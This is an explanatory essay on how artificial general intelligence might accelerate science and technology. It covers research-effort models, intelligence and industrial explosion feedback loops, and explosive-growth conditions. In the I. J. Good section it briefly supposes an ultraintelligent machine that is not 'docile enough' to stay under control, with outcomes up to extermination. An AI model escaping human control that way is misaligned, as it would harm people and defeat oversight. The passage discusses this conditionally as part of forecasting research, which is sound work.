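# How artificial general intelligence would change the pace of other technologies, and what that means for human–AGI collaboration

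## What the claim says and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Much of the writing about AGI discusses when it will arrive and how fast it would improve afterwards. A further claim is that if AGI arrives, medicine, energy, materials, robotics and most other technologies will develop much faster than they do now. The argument is that research needs trained minds, which are scarce because a scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. AGI would make minds cheap to copy, so every field that depends on research would get far more of an input it is short of and would speed up.

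The second half of the claim is that the pace and order in which other technologies arrive would affect whether people keep working with AGI or are replaced by it. Both halves are about what would happen if AGI were built, so someone can accept or reject them regardless of when they expect it to arrive.

### Minds as the scarce input

Research effort is the amount of thinking that goes into research, measured in equivalent human researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) informally measure AI's contribution by asking how many remote human researchers would contribute the same amount. Remote researchers can read, calculate, design experiments and interpret results, but they cannot handle lab equipment, so the measure leaves out laboratory work.

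Better research tools have not yet set off a runaway acceleration in technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute this to the fact that most new technologies multiply researchers' productivity once, at best. A microscope makes a biologist more productive, but it doesn't then improve itself. AGI could take over the thinking of both the biologist and the engineers who build AGI. This could create a feedback loop, in which an output returns as an input. For example, better AI could design better chips, which would allow still better AI.

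Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is more capable than large organisations of people at nearly all cognitive work. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this standard with a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs at most a tenth of the time. They set a much lower standard for AGI, roughly the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. The median person does no research, so a system that only just met this standard might do little for science, although they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. The claim about other technologies therefore depends on a stronger sense of AGI, which includes the ability to do research.

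Genewein and colleagues also list things that can be done with a digital mind but not with a brain. Its operators can copy it with everything it has learned, pause it, restart it and move it to a faster machine, and many copies can pool their experience. Universities need years to train a thousand more virologists, while a company with one AI virologist would need only enough computers to run a thousand copies.

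### Three explosions

People discussing AGI often use the word "explosion" for three different events. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* (2026), an overview from a non-profit that gives career advice, distinguishes them and gives an example of each.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that AI itself drives by doing AI research. Suppose ten million digital workers make three years of ordinary progress on algorithms in one year. In recent years, the number of models that a given stock of chips can run has at least tripled annually because of better algorithms. By the end of the year, the same chips could therefore run about 270 million workers, each more capable than before, even if nothing outside the data centre had changed.

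A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the rate of progress across technologies in general. It would begin when AGI systems started working on physics, biology and engineering. The world has about ten million human scientists, and AGI would increase total research effort many times over. 80,000 Hours illustrates the result by imagining the discoveries of the twentieth century happening in its first ten years, with penicillin, jet aircraft, DNA sequencing and the internet all appearing within two or three election cycles. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

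An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Robots would extract the materials, make the parts, assemble more robots and build the power plants to run them. 80,000 Hours starts from the example of American car factories that switched to making military aircraft in the Second World War. Today's car factories produce about 90 million vehicles a year, and after a similar switch they might produce 100 million or more human-sized robots a year.

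Each explosion could help start the next, but each could also happen largely without the others. AI might become superb at coding and AI research while remaining poor at most other work, in which case daily life would go on as before for a while. Technology could also speed up without a runaway in algorithms. 80,000 Hours describes a camp, mostly economists, that doubts the algorithmic loop and expects growing numbers of chips and robots to bring all three changes gradually, over five to twenty years. A robot economy could also keep doubling its factories using existing designs. Evidence about how fast AI can improve itself therefore does not settle how fast other technologies, such as battery chemistry, can improve.

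Faster technology also differs from faster growth in GDP, the money value of what an economy produces in a year. Genewein and colleagues describe technological progress as the passage from theoretical breakthroughs to widely available and useful technologies, and they treat GDP as a partial measure of it. Either can rise quickly without the other. An economy whose robots build more robots of the same model raises its output without inventing anything. Conversely, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this would in some ways have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years, yet it did not cause a jump in any country's GDP. So even if GDP cannot grow by 30% a year, cancer research might still go five times faster.

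### From the "last invention" to a series of changes

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument at least twice. The earlier version, in his 1959 report *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, applied it directly to other technologies. Good wrote that once a machine could design a better one, "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines", and people would no longer need to work. He thought the outcome could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

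Later writers usually quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, as the one in organism.earth's collection of Good's sayings does.

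If the machine is not docile, it may still produce further inventions, but nobody can count on their being useful to people. Good recognized this, yet the same paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error doesn't affect his conditional argument. A more serious problem is that the famous passage goes straight from designing machines to inventing in general, without mentioning experiments, materials or money. Bostrom made this step explicit in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) but did not close the gap. He argued that superintelligence would bring explosive progress in every scientific and technological field because it would do the research itself, with superhuman efficiency.

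Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lowered the requirement in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA: a single AI system, or a collection of them, that can do everything people do to advance science and technology. Some systems might write papers, while others design experiments or manufacturing processes, judge the results, or manage the other systems. Such a collection could be narrower than AGI because it would not need skills unrelated to research, such as consoling the bereaved or writing novels. It would only have to be as good as human scientists, not better, and able to find cheaper ways of making more of itself.

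Karnofsky's account depends on a feedback loop in which more ideas lead to more minds, and more minds lead to more ideas. The loop is weak with human minds because the population can grow only so fast, whatever people invent. With PASTA, ideas about how to make more and better AI systems would produce more systems, which would have more ideas. Karnofsky said the loop did not yet apply to the AI of 2021. Those systems helped with innovation, but they could not do everything needed to have new ideas and get themselves copied more efficiently, so people remained the bottleneck.

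The word "all" is the most vulnerable part of the account, because if a small part of the work still needs people, that part may limit the speed of everything else. In a supplement to *The Most Important Century*, the series that includes the piece, Karnofsky conceded that he could have done more to address how complete the automation has to be. The definition of PASTA also specifies what the systems can do but not how much faster science would go as a result, so the size of the speed-up needs a separate argument.

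Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and progress could come along all of them at once: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AIs that achieve more together than any member could alone, and AI that improves AI. Frictions such as cost, a shortage of training data and the tendency of research to get harder as a field advances work against this progress. Acceleration and deceleration may both be exponential, in which case a modest difference between their rates decides the long-run outcome. That difference is hard to measure at the start. With low confidence, they think AI is less likely to stall exactly at the human level than to either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly through AGI to a weak form of superintelligence.

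On that outlook, AGI is more a stage in a longer process than an endpoint. Genewein and colleagues suggest that it might bring a series of transformative changes, as AI-enabled breakthroughs arrive across many areas of science and technology, rather than the familiar picture of one great jolt with a settled world before and after it. Their claim is more cautious than Good's. They do not promise that superintelligence could cure ageing, and they allow that AGI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to absorb. They also assume that people will have made AI sufficiently safe and aligned with human aims, much as Good's claim was conditional on control sixty years earlier, and they warn that this is a significant assumption.

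The other condition, that AGI arrives at all, can be partly met, because current systems already do part of the work. *From AGI to ASI* gives examples that include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time; faster methods for multiplying matrices; and teams of AI agents that propose new uses for existing drugs. Another example, improvements to chip circuits that went into production, is a small working instance of a feedback loop.

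Some of this work is very expensive today but may become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call this prospect "cognitive industrialization" and find some degree of it highly plausible even if the best models stop improving. Part of the saving could disappear, for example if useful work comes to need much larger models, or if attackers and defenders in computer security keep outspending each other. Still, research could speed up somewhat without AGI. The strong claim, that every research-dependent field speeds up, is harder to support without AGI because people would still have to do whatever the systems could not.

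### Why the pace matters for people

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an AI-driven acceleration would be uneven. Technology would move faster, but people would think, learn and talk at the same speed as now, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. If every process sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the inventions of the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If the events of that century sped up tenfold too, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

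In human–AGI collaboration, people contribute something to the result, or to the choice of goals, that AGI alone would not. In replacement, adding people to the work no longer improves it, and people no longer direct it. Rapid progress in other technologies could push towards replacement by giving AI abilities it still depends on people for, such as skilled manual work, or by shortening the time people have to understand a choice before they must make it. Progress could also favour collaboration if the technologies that come early strengthen human abilities or help people judge what AI proposes. The order in which technologies arrive therefore matters as well as the speed.

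Genewein and colleagues come close to the same boundary when they consider, but decline to adopt, a "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They note a common failure to recognise that even if people could add no thinking to the work, they would still be needed to put the system to uses that people find worthwhile. Human direction could therefore keep its value even if human labour lost its own. How effective that direction was would depend on whether people could follow the work well enough to judge it, which would become harder as technology moved faster.

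## Why more research effort would mean faster technology

MacAskill and Moorhouse put numbers on the claim that AGI would speed up technology in general. Their argument, which they published in March 2025, has four premises:

1. Human research effort grows slowly, by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold, and efficiency gains let the same chips do about ten times as much work of a given quality.
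3. Once AI research effort has caught up with human research effort, the total therefore grows far faster than it did before.
4. More research effort leads to faster technological progress, even though each advance is harder to make than the last.

They conclude that AI would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They define a century's worth as the improvement that 100 years would bring if the number of researchers kept growing at its average pace of the past century.

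The third premise explains why AI could add little to science for years and then a great deal. Suppose the world has ten million human researchers, AI contributes as much as 100,000 more, and AI's contribution grows 25-fold a year. After one year, AI contributes as much as 2.5 million researchers, and total effort has risen by about a quarter. After two years, it contributes as much as 62.5 million, and total effort has grown almost sixfold since the year before. A modest effect on science before AI's contribution matches that of humans is therefore weak evidence against the argument.

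### How effort turns into technology

The fourth premise needs a formula that relates research effort to progress. Economists call this an ideas production function. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard one:

g = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

- **A** is the level of technology. In practice economists measure it by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment.
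- **g** is the yearly growth rate of A, or the pace of progress.
- **S** is research effort.
- **α** (alpha) is a constant for how productive research is.
- **λ** (lambda) sets how much a larger research workforce raises the pace. If λ were 1, twice the researchers would make progress twice as fast.
- **β** (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

The formula accounts for two effects that slow progress. One is duplication, because researchers who work at the same time sometimes make the same discovery or follow the same dead end. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast.

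Returns to research effort also diminish because people tend to find the easy ideas first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimates that the effective number of researchers rose roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed about the same. If duplication explained none of this gap, β would be about 3.1. Setting λ to 0.75 attributes part of the gap to duplication and lowers β to 2.4, the value that MacAskill and Moorhouse use.

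We can't tell from history how much each brake has slowed progress, and this matters for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows and has to recruit less able people. Copies of an AI system don't get worse as their number grows. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, λ should be closer to 1 for AI, and progress would be faster than calculated.

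If research effort grows at a constant rate, the long-run pace of progress is also constant, and equals λ times the growth rate of effort, divided by β. If effort grows 4% a year, the pace of progress is 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Progress at today's pace therefore depends on a research workforce that keeps growing. People cannot sustain that forever, because the world's population grows only about 1% a year, and that rate is falling.

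### Why ten times the pace takes about 600 times the effort

At 1.25% a year, technology improves about 3.5-fold in a century. To fit this into ten years, progress must run at ten times its usual pace throughout. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse work out the effort required:

1. Because of duplication, ten times the effort would not give ten times the pace. S^0.75 has to rise tenfold, so S has to rise by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5-fold.
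2. That increase would achieve the faster pace only at the start, because ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly as before. Effort normally has to grow 4% a year to keep progress steady, so it now has to grow 40% a year.
3. Ten years of 40% growth multiply effort by 1.4^10, or about 29.
4. Together, the two steps require 21.5 × 29, or about 620 times the original effort.

This calculation assumes that effort jumps 21-fold on the first day. If effort instead grows at a constant rate, it starts below that level and must exceed it later to compensate. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the necessary growth at around 100% a year, or about a thousandfold over the decade. Solving the equation with continuously rising effort gives a somewhat stricter requirement of about 120% a year, or 2,700-fold. Human researchers could not meet either requirement, because at 4% a year their effort grows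 by less than half in a decade.

AI might exceed both by a wide margin. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious case, AI catches up with human researchers only after power shortages have stopped training runs from getting larger, and it does not drive runaway improvement in its own software. Each year, computing power for running models doubles and efficiency improves 2.5-fold, so AI effort grows fivefold, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In their faster case, AI catches up sooner and speeds up its own improvement. Effort then grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold in a decade.

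They calculate that even the cautious case would deliver more than 300 years of progress in ten. If growth is treated as continuous, the cautious case gives slightly less, about 280 years, and the faster case gives about 660. The faster case involves ten million times as much effort by the end as the cautious one, but yields less than two and a half times as much progress. In the long run, each tenfold increase in effort roughly doubles the level of technology, which would take about 58 years at the usual pace. So a large error in the estimate of AI effort causes a much smaller error in the estimate of progress.

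The formula is a bigger source of doubt. Economists fitted it to ninety years in which research effort rose about 20-fold, and the cautious case applies it to a ten million-fold rise in ten years. Formulas that fit the past equally well can give very different results for so large an increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount. This might happen if extra researchers ran out of work they could do in parallel. A ten million-fold increase would then raise progress from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about thirteen times the starting pace.

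Progress would reach 19.6% only at the end of the decade. It would average about 10.5% over the ten years, which amounts to some 70 years of progress, short of a century. The alternative formula also doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under this formula the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

### Whether AI effort is growing that fast

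The figure for chips has remained accurate since 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

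The number of AI systems the world can run depends on all the chips in use, including older ones. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year between 2022 and early 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too.

Raw computing power also understates how much newer chips help run agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026, Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. By that estimate, the 2.5 in the second premise was too low for that year.

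The tenfold gain in efficiency is less certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer it mainly from prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04 per million. More recent data show an even steeper fall. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

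AI prices can fall even if each chip runs no more AI systems than before, because sellers may accept lower profits and the chips themselves get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the fall in prices by the growth in computing power therefore counts some of the hardware improvement twice. Multiplying Roodman's 13 by Li's 4.6 to conclude that AI effort is growing 60-fold a year would be a worse error.

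Estimates meant to isolate efficiency are lower. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make models with public weights about three times as efficient to run each year. A footnote in MacAskill and Moorhouse implies a similar figure. Their main text assumes that doubling effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) halves the cost of running a model of given ability, but in the footnote's derivation, halving that cost takes a fourfold increase. Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year, so the footnote implies that models became only about three times cheaper to run each year. Multiplied by 2.5 for chips, a threefold gain means that AI effort grows about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

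*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a still lower estimate. Based on more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models, it finds that the price of AI of constant quality roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, use so many more tokens. Roodman's measure, the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, is more relevant here than Zhu's measure of market prices, since a research organisation would choose the cheapest adequate model. But Zhu's figures suggest that buyers have been using the efficiency gains to get more thinking per task, which leaves less computing power for extra AI workers. That may still be worthwhile if the additional thinking produces better research.

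Both studies rely on benchmarks, and some benchmark questions may have leaked into the models' training data. When Zhu excluded the suspect benchmarks, the models' ranking barely changed. But the estimated yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, which is large compared with the headline estimate of 0.73.

The second premise therefore looks too optimistic, but a much weaker one would still support the conclusion. If efficiency only doubles each year, as Zhu's main index implies, AI effort grows about fivefold a year, which matches the cautious case. Even with no efficiency gains, if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years after AI caught up, the original formula would give about 125 years of progress.

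### Whether an AI researcher counts as a researcher

The weakest premise, which the list leaves implicit, is that a unit of AI effort is worth a unit of human effort. This is true by definition at the point when AI catches up, because MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI has caught up when it contributes as much as doubling the human research workforce would. After that, they assume that AI effort rises in step with the number of AI systems. They consider this reasonable but accept that others may disagree.

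Counting AI workers can be very misleading about when that moment arrives. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over two years could run enough of today's best agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. They stress that the comparison covers only hours and that the quality of the work varies. If all these agents did research and each counted as a tenth of a researcher, they would contribute more than the world's ten million scientists. If each counted as a thousandth, they would add between 1% and 7% to the current research workforce.

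The table shows how such discounts change the cautious case, in which AI effort grows fivefold a year. The ten years begin when AI would equal human researchers if each unit of AI effort counted in full. All figures use the same formula and assume that effort rises continuously.

| What AI effort is worth | How long it keeps growing | Years of ordinary progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The same as human effort | Ten years | About 280 |
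| A tenth as much | Ten years | About 220 |
| A thousandth as much | Ten years | About 110 |
| The same as human effort | Four years | About 110 |
| The same as human effort | Three years | About 75 |
| A tenth as much | Four years | About 60 |
| A thousandth as much | Four years | About 12 |

A fixed discount on AI effort does little harm to the argument if growth continues, because it only delays the moment when AI catches up. At fivefold growth, AI effort worth a tenth as much as human effort catches up about 17 months later, and AI effort worth a thousandth as much a little over four years later. The argument also holds if growth ends early but AI effort counts in full. But it fails if both happen. If AI effort is worth a thousandth as much and stops growing after four years, it never catches up with human effort, and the decade brings about 12 years of progress instead of the usual ten.

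A discount that grows with the number of AI systems reduces projected progress more than a fixed one. Copies of one model may share blind spots, so the millionth copy may add less than the second. If each doubling of the AI workforce raised its research contribution by only 41%, ten years of fivefold growth would still produce about 100 years of progress, or about 55 years if each doubling added only 26%.

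On the other hand, the calculation may be too low, because it assumes that developers use every gain to run more AI systems of the same quality, when they could build smarter ones instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an increase in ability can be worth a vast increase in numbers, and give the example of a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the world". Four strong players suggested moves for the world, tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted, and Kasparov won. The game supports the sceptic equally well, since a huge crowd of weaker players could not make up for the difference in strength. If AI systems lack some ability that important discoveries require, more copies may not help much, whereas a better model might.

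How long AI effort keeps growing depends partly on money. At first, companies can increase research effort quickly by diverting chips from other uses. Emberson describes such a surge among OpenAI's own researchers in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, with usage valued at the prices outside customers pay. Once research uses most of the chips, the surge ends and further growth requires a larger supply of computing power.

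At the current trend, the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year while performance per dollar grows only 1.49-fold, so spending on chips has to rise about 68% a year, or nearly 180-fold over ten years. Li and Bye put today's spending on chips and data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so it would reach tens of trillions, a large share of current world output. In the cautious case, computing power only doubles each year, which would still require about 19 times today's spending after ten years. Companies could afford that only if AI were already earning enormous sums, or if chips began to improve much faster.

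## How progress in one technology speeds up another

The calculations so far start from a growth rate for AI effort, such as fivefold a year, and estimate its effect on technology. But technology also affects AI effort, because better software and chips let developers run more AI systems, and developers can spend the revenue from those systems on more chips.

Whether the growth rate rises in a feedback loop like this depends on how much of each gain returns as further gains. Compound interest is also a feedback loop, yet a savings account can grow at the same rate every year.

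### When a loop accelerates

Let S be the quality of AI software, for instance the number of AI researchers of a given ability that a fixed stock of chips can run. (In the previous section's formula, S stood for research effort.) Suppose that the speed at which software improves depends only on how good it already is:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left side is the improvement per unit of time. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β), so the outcome depends on whether β is positive, zero or negative. The table assumes the first doubling of S takes a year.

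| β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 23 years | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| −0.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | S reaches infinity after 3.4 years |

When β is below zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Some limit that the equation leaves out would prevent that, but the equation could still describe a huge rise in capability before the limit is reached.

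With a fixed number of human researchers, β is above zero in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, because ideas get harder to find. When AI does some of the research, better software has the same effect as adding researchers. If AI does a share f of the research, the right side of the equation becomes S^f × S^(1−β), which has the same effect as lowering β by f. The growth rate of software therefore keeps rising by itself only if f is greater than β.

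### Whether software could run away alone

The feedback loop is fastest in software because developers can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while a better chip has to be manufactured first. The AI research workforce could also be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If AI systems matched expert researchers with today's computing power per run, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

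Whether progress would keep accelerating with such a workforce depends on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call r. It equals λ divided by β, where λ sets how much a larger research workforce raises the pace of progress. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the ranges around these estimates are wide. The 90% range for one area runs from 0.38 to 2.7, and only one of the three ranges is entirely above 1.

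The components of the ratio give another reason for caution. Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. That λ means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas standard growth models keep λ at or below 1 because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. Capping λ at 1 and leaving β unchanged would lower r to 0.99, just below the threshold for a runaway.

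Chan and colleagues point out biases in both directions. Computing power grew alongside the research workforce, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out the large improvements that developers have made to models after initial training. Software progress may also depend on experiments that need ever more computing power, in which case extra AI researchers would have to wait for chips.

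Direct evidence of a self-sustaining loop is still lacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes improving a product of research, such as the code that runs on a chip, from improving the research process itself. AI agents already improve research products extensively. Some recent systems also improve themselves at coding and other tasks, but it is unclear how well this works for making frontier AI research more efficient. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains so far are too small to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

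### Two loops that would fade alone

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model an "innovation network" in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, an effect called a spillover. The model appears in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

Two technologies are enough to show why spillovers matter. Let H be the quality of chips (H for hardware), and suppose that each technology helps research on the other:

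dS/dt = H^a × S^(1−βS)

dH/dt = S^b × H^(1−βH)

The exponent a measures how strongly better chips speed up software research, and b measures how strongly better software speeds up chip research. βS and βH measure how quickly returns diminish in software and chip research. When both are above zero, progress in each technology would slow if the other stopped improving. Progress in both keeps accelerating if a × b is greater than βS × βH, meaning the spillovers outweigh the diminishing returns.

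For example, let βS be 1, βH be 0.2, and a and b both be 0.5. One doubling of chip quality eventually produces half a doubling of software quality, which then produces 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 1.25, doublings of chip quality. Because this is more than the original doubling, the next round is bigger. If b were only 0.3, the same doubling would lead to just 0.75 further doublings of chip quality, and each round would be smaller than the last.

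The low value of βH reflects the unusually large gains that chip research has produced. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. Investment therefore doubled about four times and computing power about twenty times, or nearly five times per doubling of investment, which implies a βH of roughly 0.2. 80,000 Hours describes this as a fivefold increase in computing power per doubling of investment, but its own figures imply an increase of about 27-fold.

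Part of this loop already exists. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, which Chan and colleagues cite, uses AI to arrange the blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in the processors it trains its AI models on, so AI has helped to design the hardware that produces later AI. This example doesn't show that the spillover is large, because layout is only one step in designing a chip, and a better layout does not shorten the years it takes to build a chip factory.

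### How money closes the loop

AI can also lead to more AI without any invention, because owners can spend the money their AI systems earn on more chips of the same design. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker. It could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, so companies would want to buy as many as factories could make.

80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than that for the software loop. Leading AI companies' computing power has been growing three- to fourfold a year, and their revenue four- to fivefold. That pattern fits the loop but does not establish it, because investors have paid for many of the chips in advance, hoping for future revenue. Earnings per chip would also fall as AI work became abundant. 80,000 Hours expects the loop to stall once everyone has a hundred PhD-level assistants checking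 every small decision, unless robots give AI physical work to do.

Epoch AI's GATE model simulates how reinvestment in computing hardware could speed up economic growth. According to 80,000 Hours, it starts with AI that can do 10% of economically important tasks. With the default settings, world output doubles within five years, by which time it is growing 20% a year, and after fifteen years it is 30 times its starting level. These results depend on continued investment enabling AI to do more and more tasks.

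The economic loop also includes research in every field. Higher output can pay for more laboratories, instruments and AI researchers, and their discoveries can raise output further. This route is slower than the others because the difficulty of finding new ideas has been rising much faster outside computing than within it.

### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson and colleagues combine the technological and economic loops in one condition. Growth is explosive, which in their model means that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if

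fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

- **fY, fS, fH and fA** are the shares of the work that AI does in producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) and all other research (A).
- **βS, βH and βA** set how quickly ideas get harder to find in each of the three kinds of research.
- **α** is capital's share of output, the part that comes from machines and buildings instead of labour. (In the previous section, α was a constant for how productive research is.)

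To see where the terms come from, suppose that the total amount of AI labour rises by 1%. AI labour here means the number of computers multiplied by the quality of their chips and software. The increase comes back along four routes:

1. Software research effort rises by fS%, so software eventually improves by fS/βS%.
2. Chip research effort rises by fH%, so chips eventually improve by fH/βH%.
3. AI produces more goods and services, and part of the extra output buys computers. In the long run, the number of computers rises by fY%.
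4. Other research effort rises by fA%, which eventually raises productivity by fA/βA%. Output rises by more than that, because a richer economy also builds more machines. Dividing by 1−α accounts for the extra machines.

If the four returns add up to more than 1%, each pass through the loop produces a larger gain than the last. If they add up to less, growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as a growing human workforce, sustains it.

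Davidson and colleagues set βS at 1, βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1. The βA value matches the previous section's estimate for the whole economy, assuming no duplication. The table shows what each kind of work contributes when α is one third, a conventional value.

| Work that AI does | Contribution if AI does all of it | Share that reaches the threshold by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
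| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 0.48 | Not even 100% is enough |
| Production | 1 | 100% |

The contributions add up to about 7.5, so AI would need to do only about 13% of the work in every sector to reach the threshold. It could also reach the threshold by doing 17% of software and chip research and no other work, or 20% of chip research alone. Software research alone reaches the threshold only when AI does all of it, and it would then grow at a steady exponential rate.

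These percentages are surprisingly low. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic measured only its own work, whereas fS covers the whole field. If fS were also 26%, the software term would be 0.26, and AI would have to do about 15% of chip research to supply the rest.

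The result depends heavily on the chip estimate, which accounts for two thirds of the total in the table. If ideas in chip research got harder to find as quickly as they do in software, with a βH of 1, the share of work that AI would have to do in every sector would rise from 13% to about 29%, which is still far from full automation.

### How soon growth would explode

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simulation to recent trends in AI. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. With these shares, the sum in the condition is about 1.32. The 5% matters a great deal, because automating software research alone would leave the sum at 1.

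The six years depend on the uncertain software estimate and on AI being able to take over software research completely, which is the hardest part to establish. If r for software is 0.38, the bottom of the widest range that Chan and colleagues report, full automation of software research would contribute 0.38 instead of 1. The sum would fall to about 0.70, and growth would not explode. A little more automation would reverse this, because doing 10% of the work in the other sectors instead of 5% would bring the sum back above 1. If βH were also 1, AI would have to do about a quarter of the work in those sectors to bring the sum above 1.

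Growth may take a long time to explode even if the condition is met. In the single-technology equation, if β is −0.01 and the first doubling takes a year, the singularity is about 145 years away. Its date depends on technology's initial rate of improvement and how far the system is above the threshold, so speed has to be estimated separately.

Chan and colleagues estimate a timeline for software alone. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent gains in training efficiency. With their average values for λ and β, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. This is much quicker than the six-year simulation, mainly because software progress can keep accelerating by itself when r is well above 1. The two results are not fully independent, since Davidson and Korinek worked on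 both papers.

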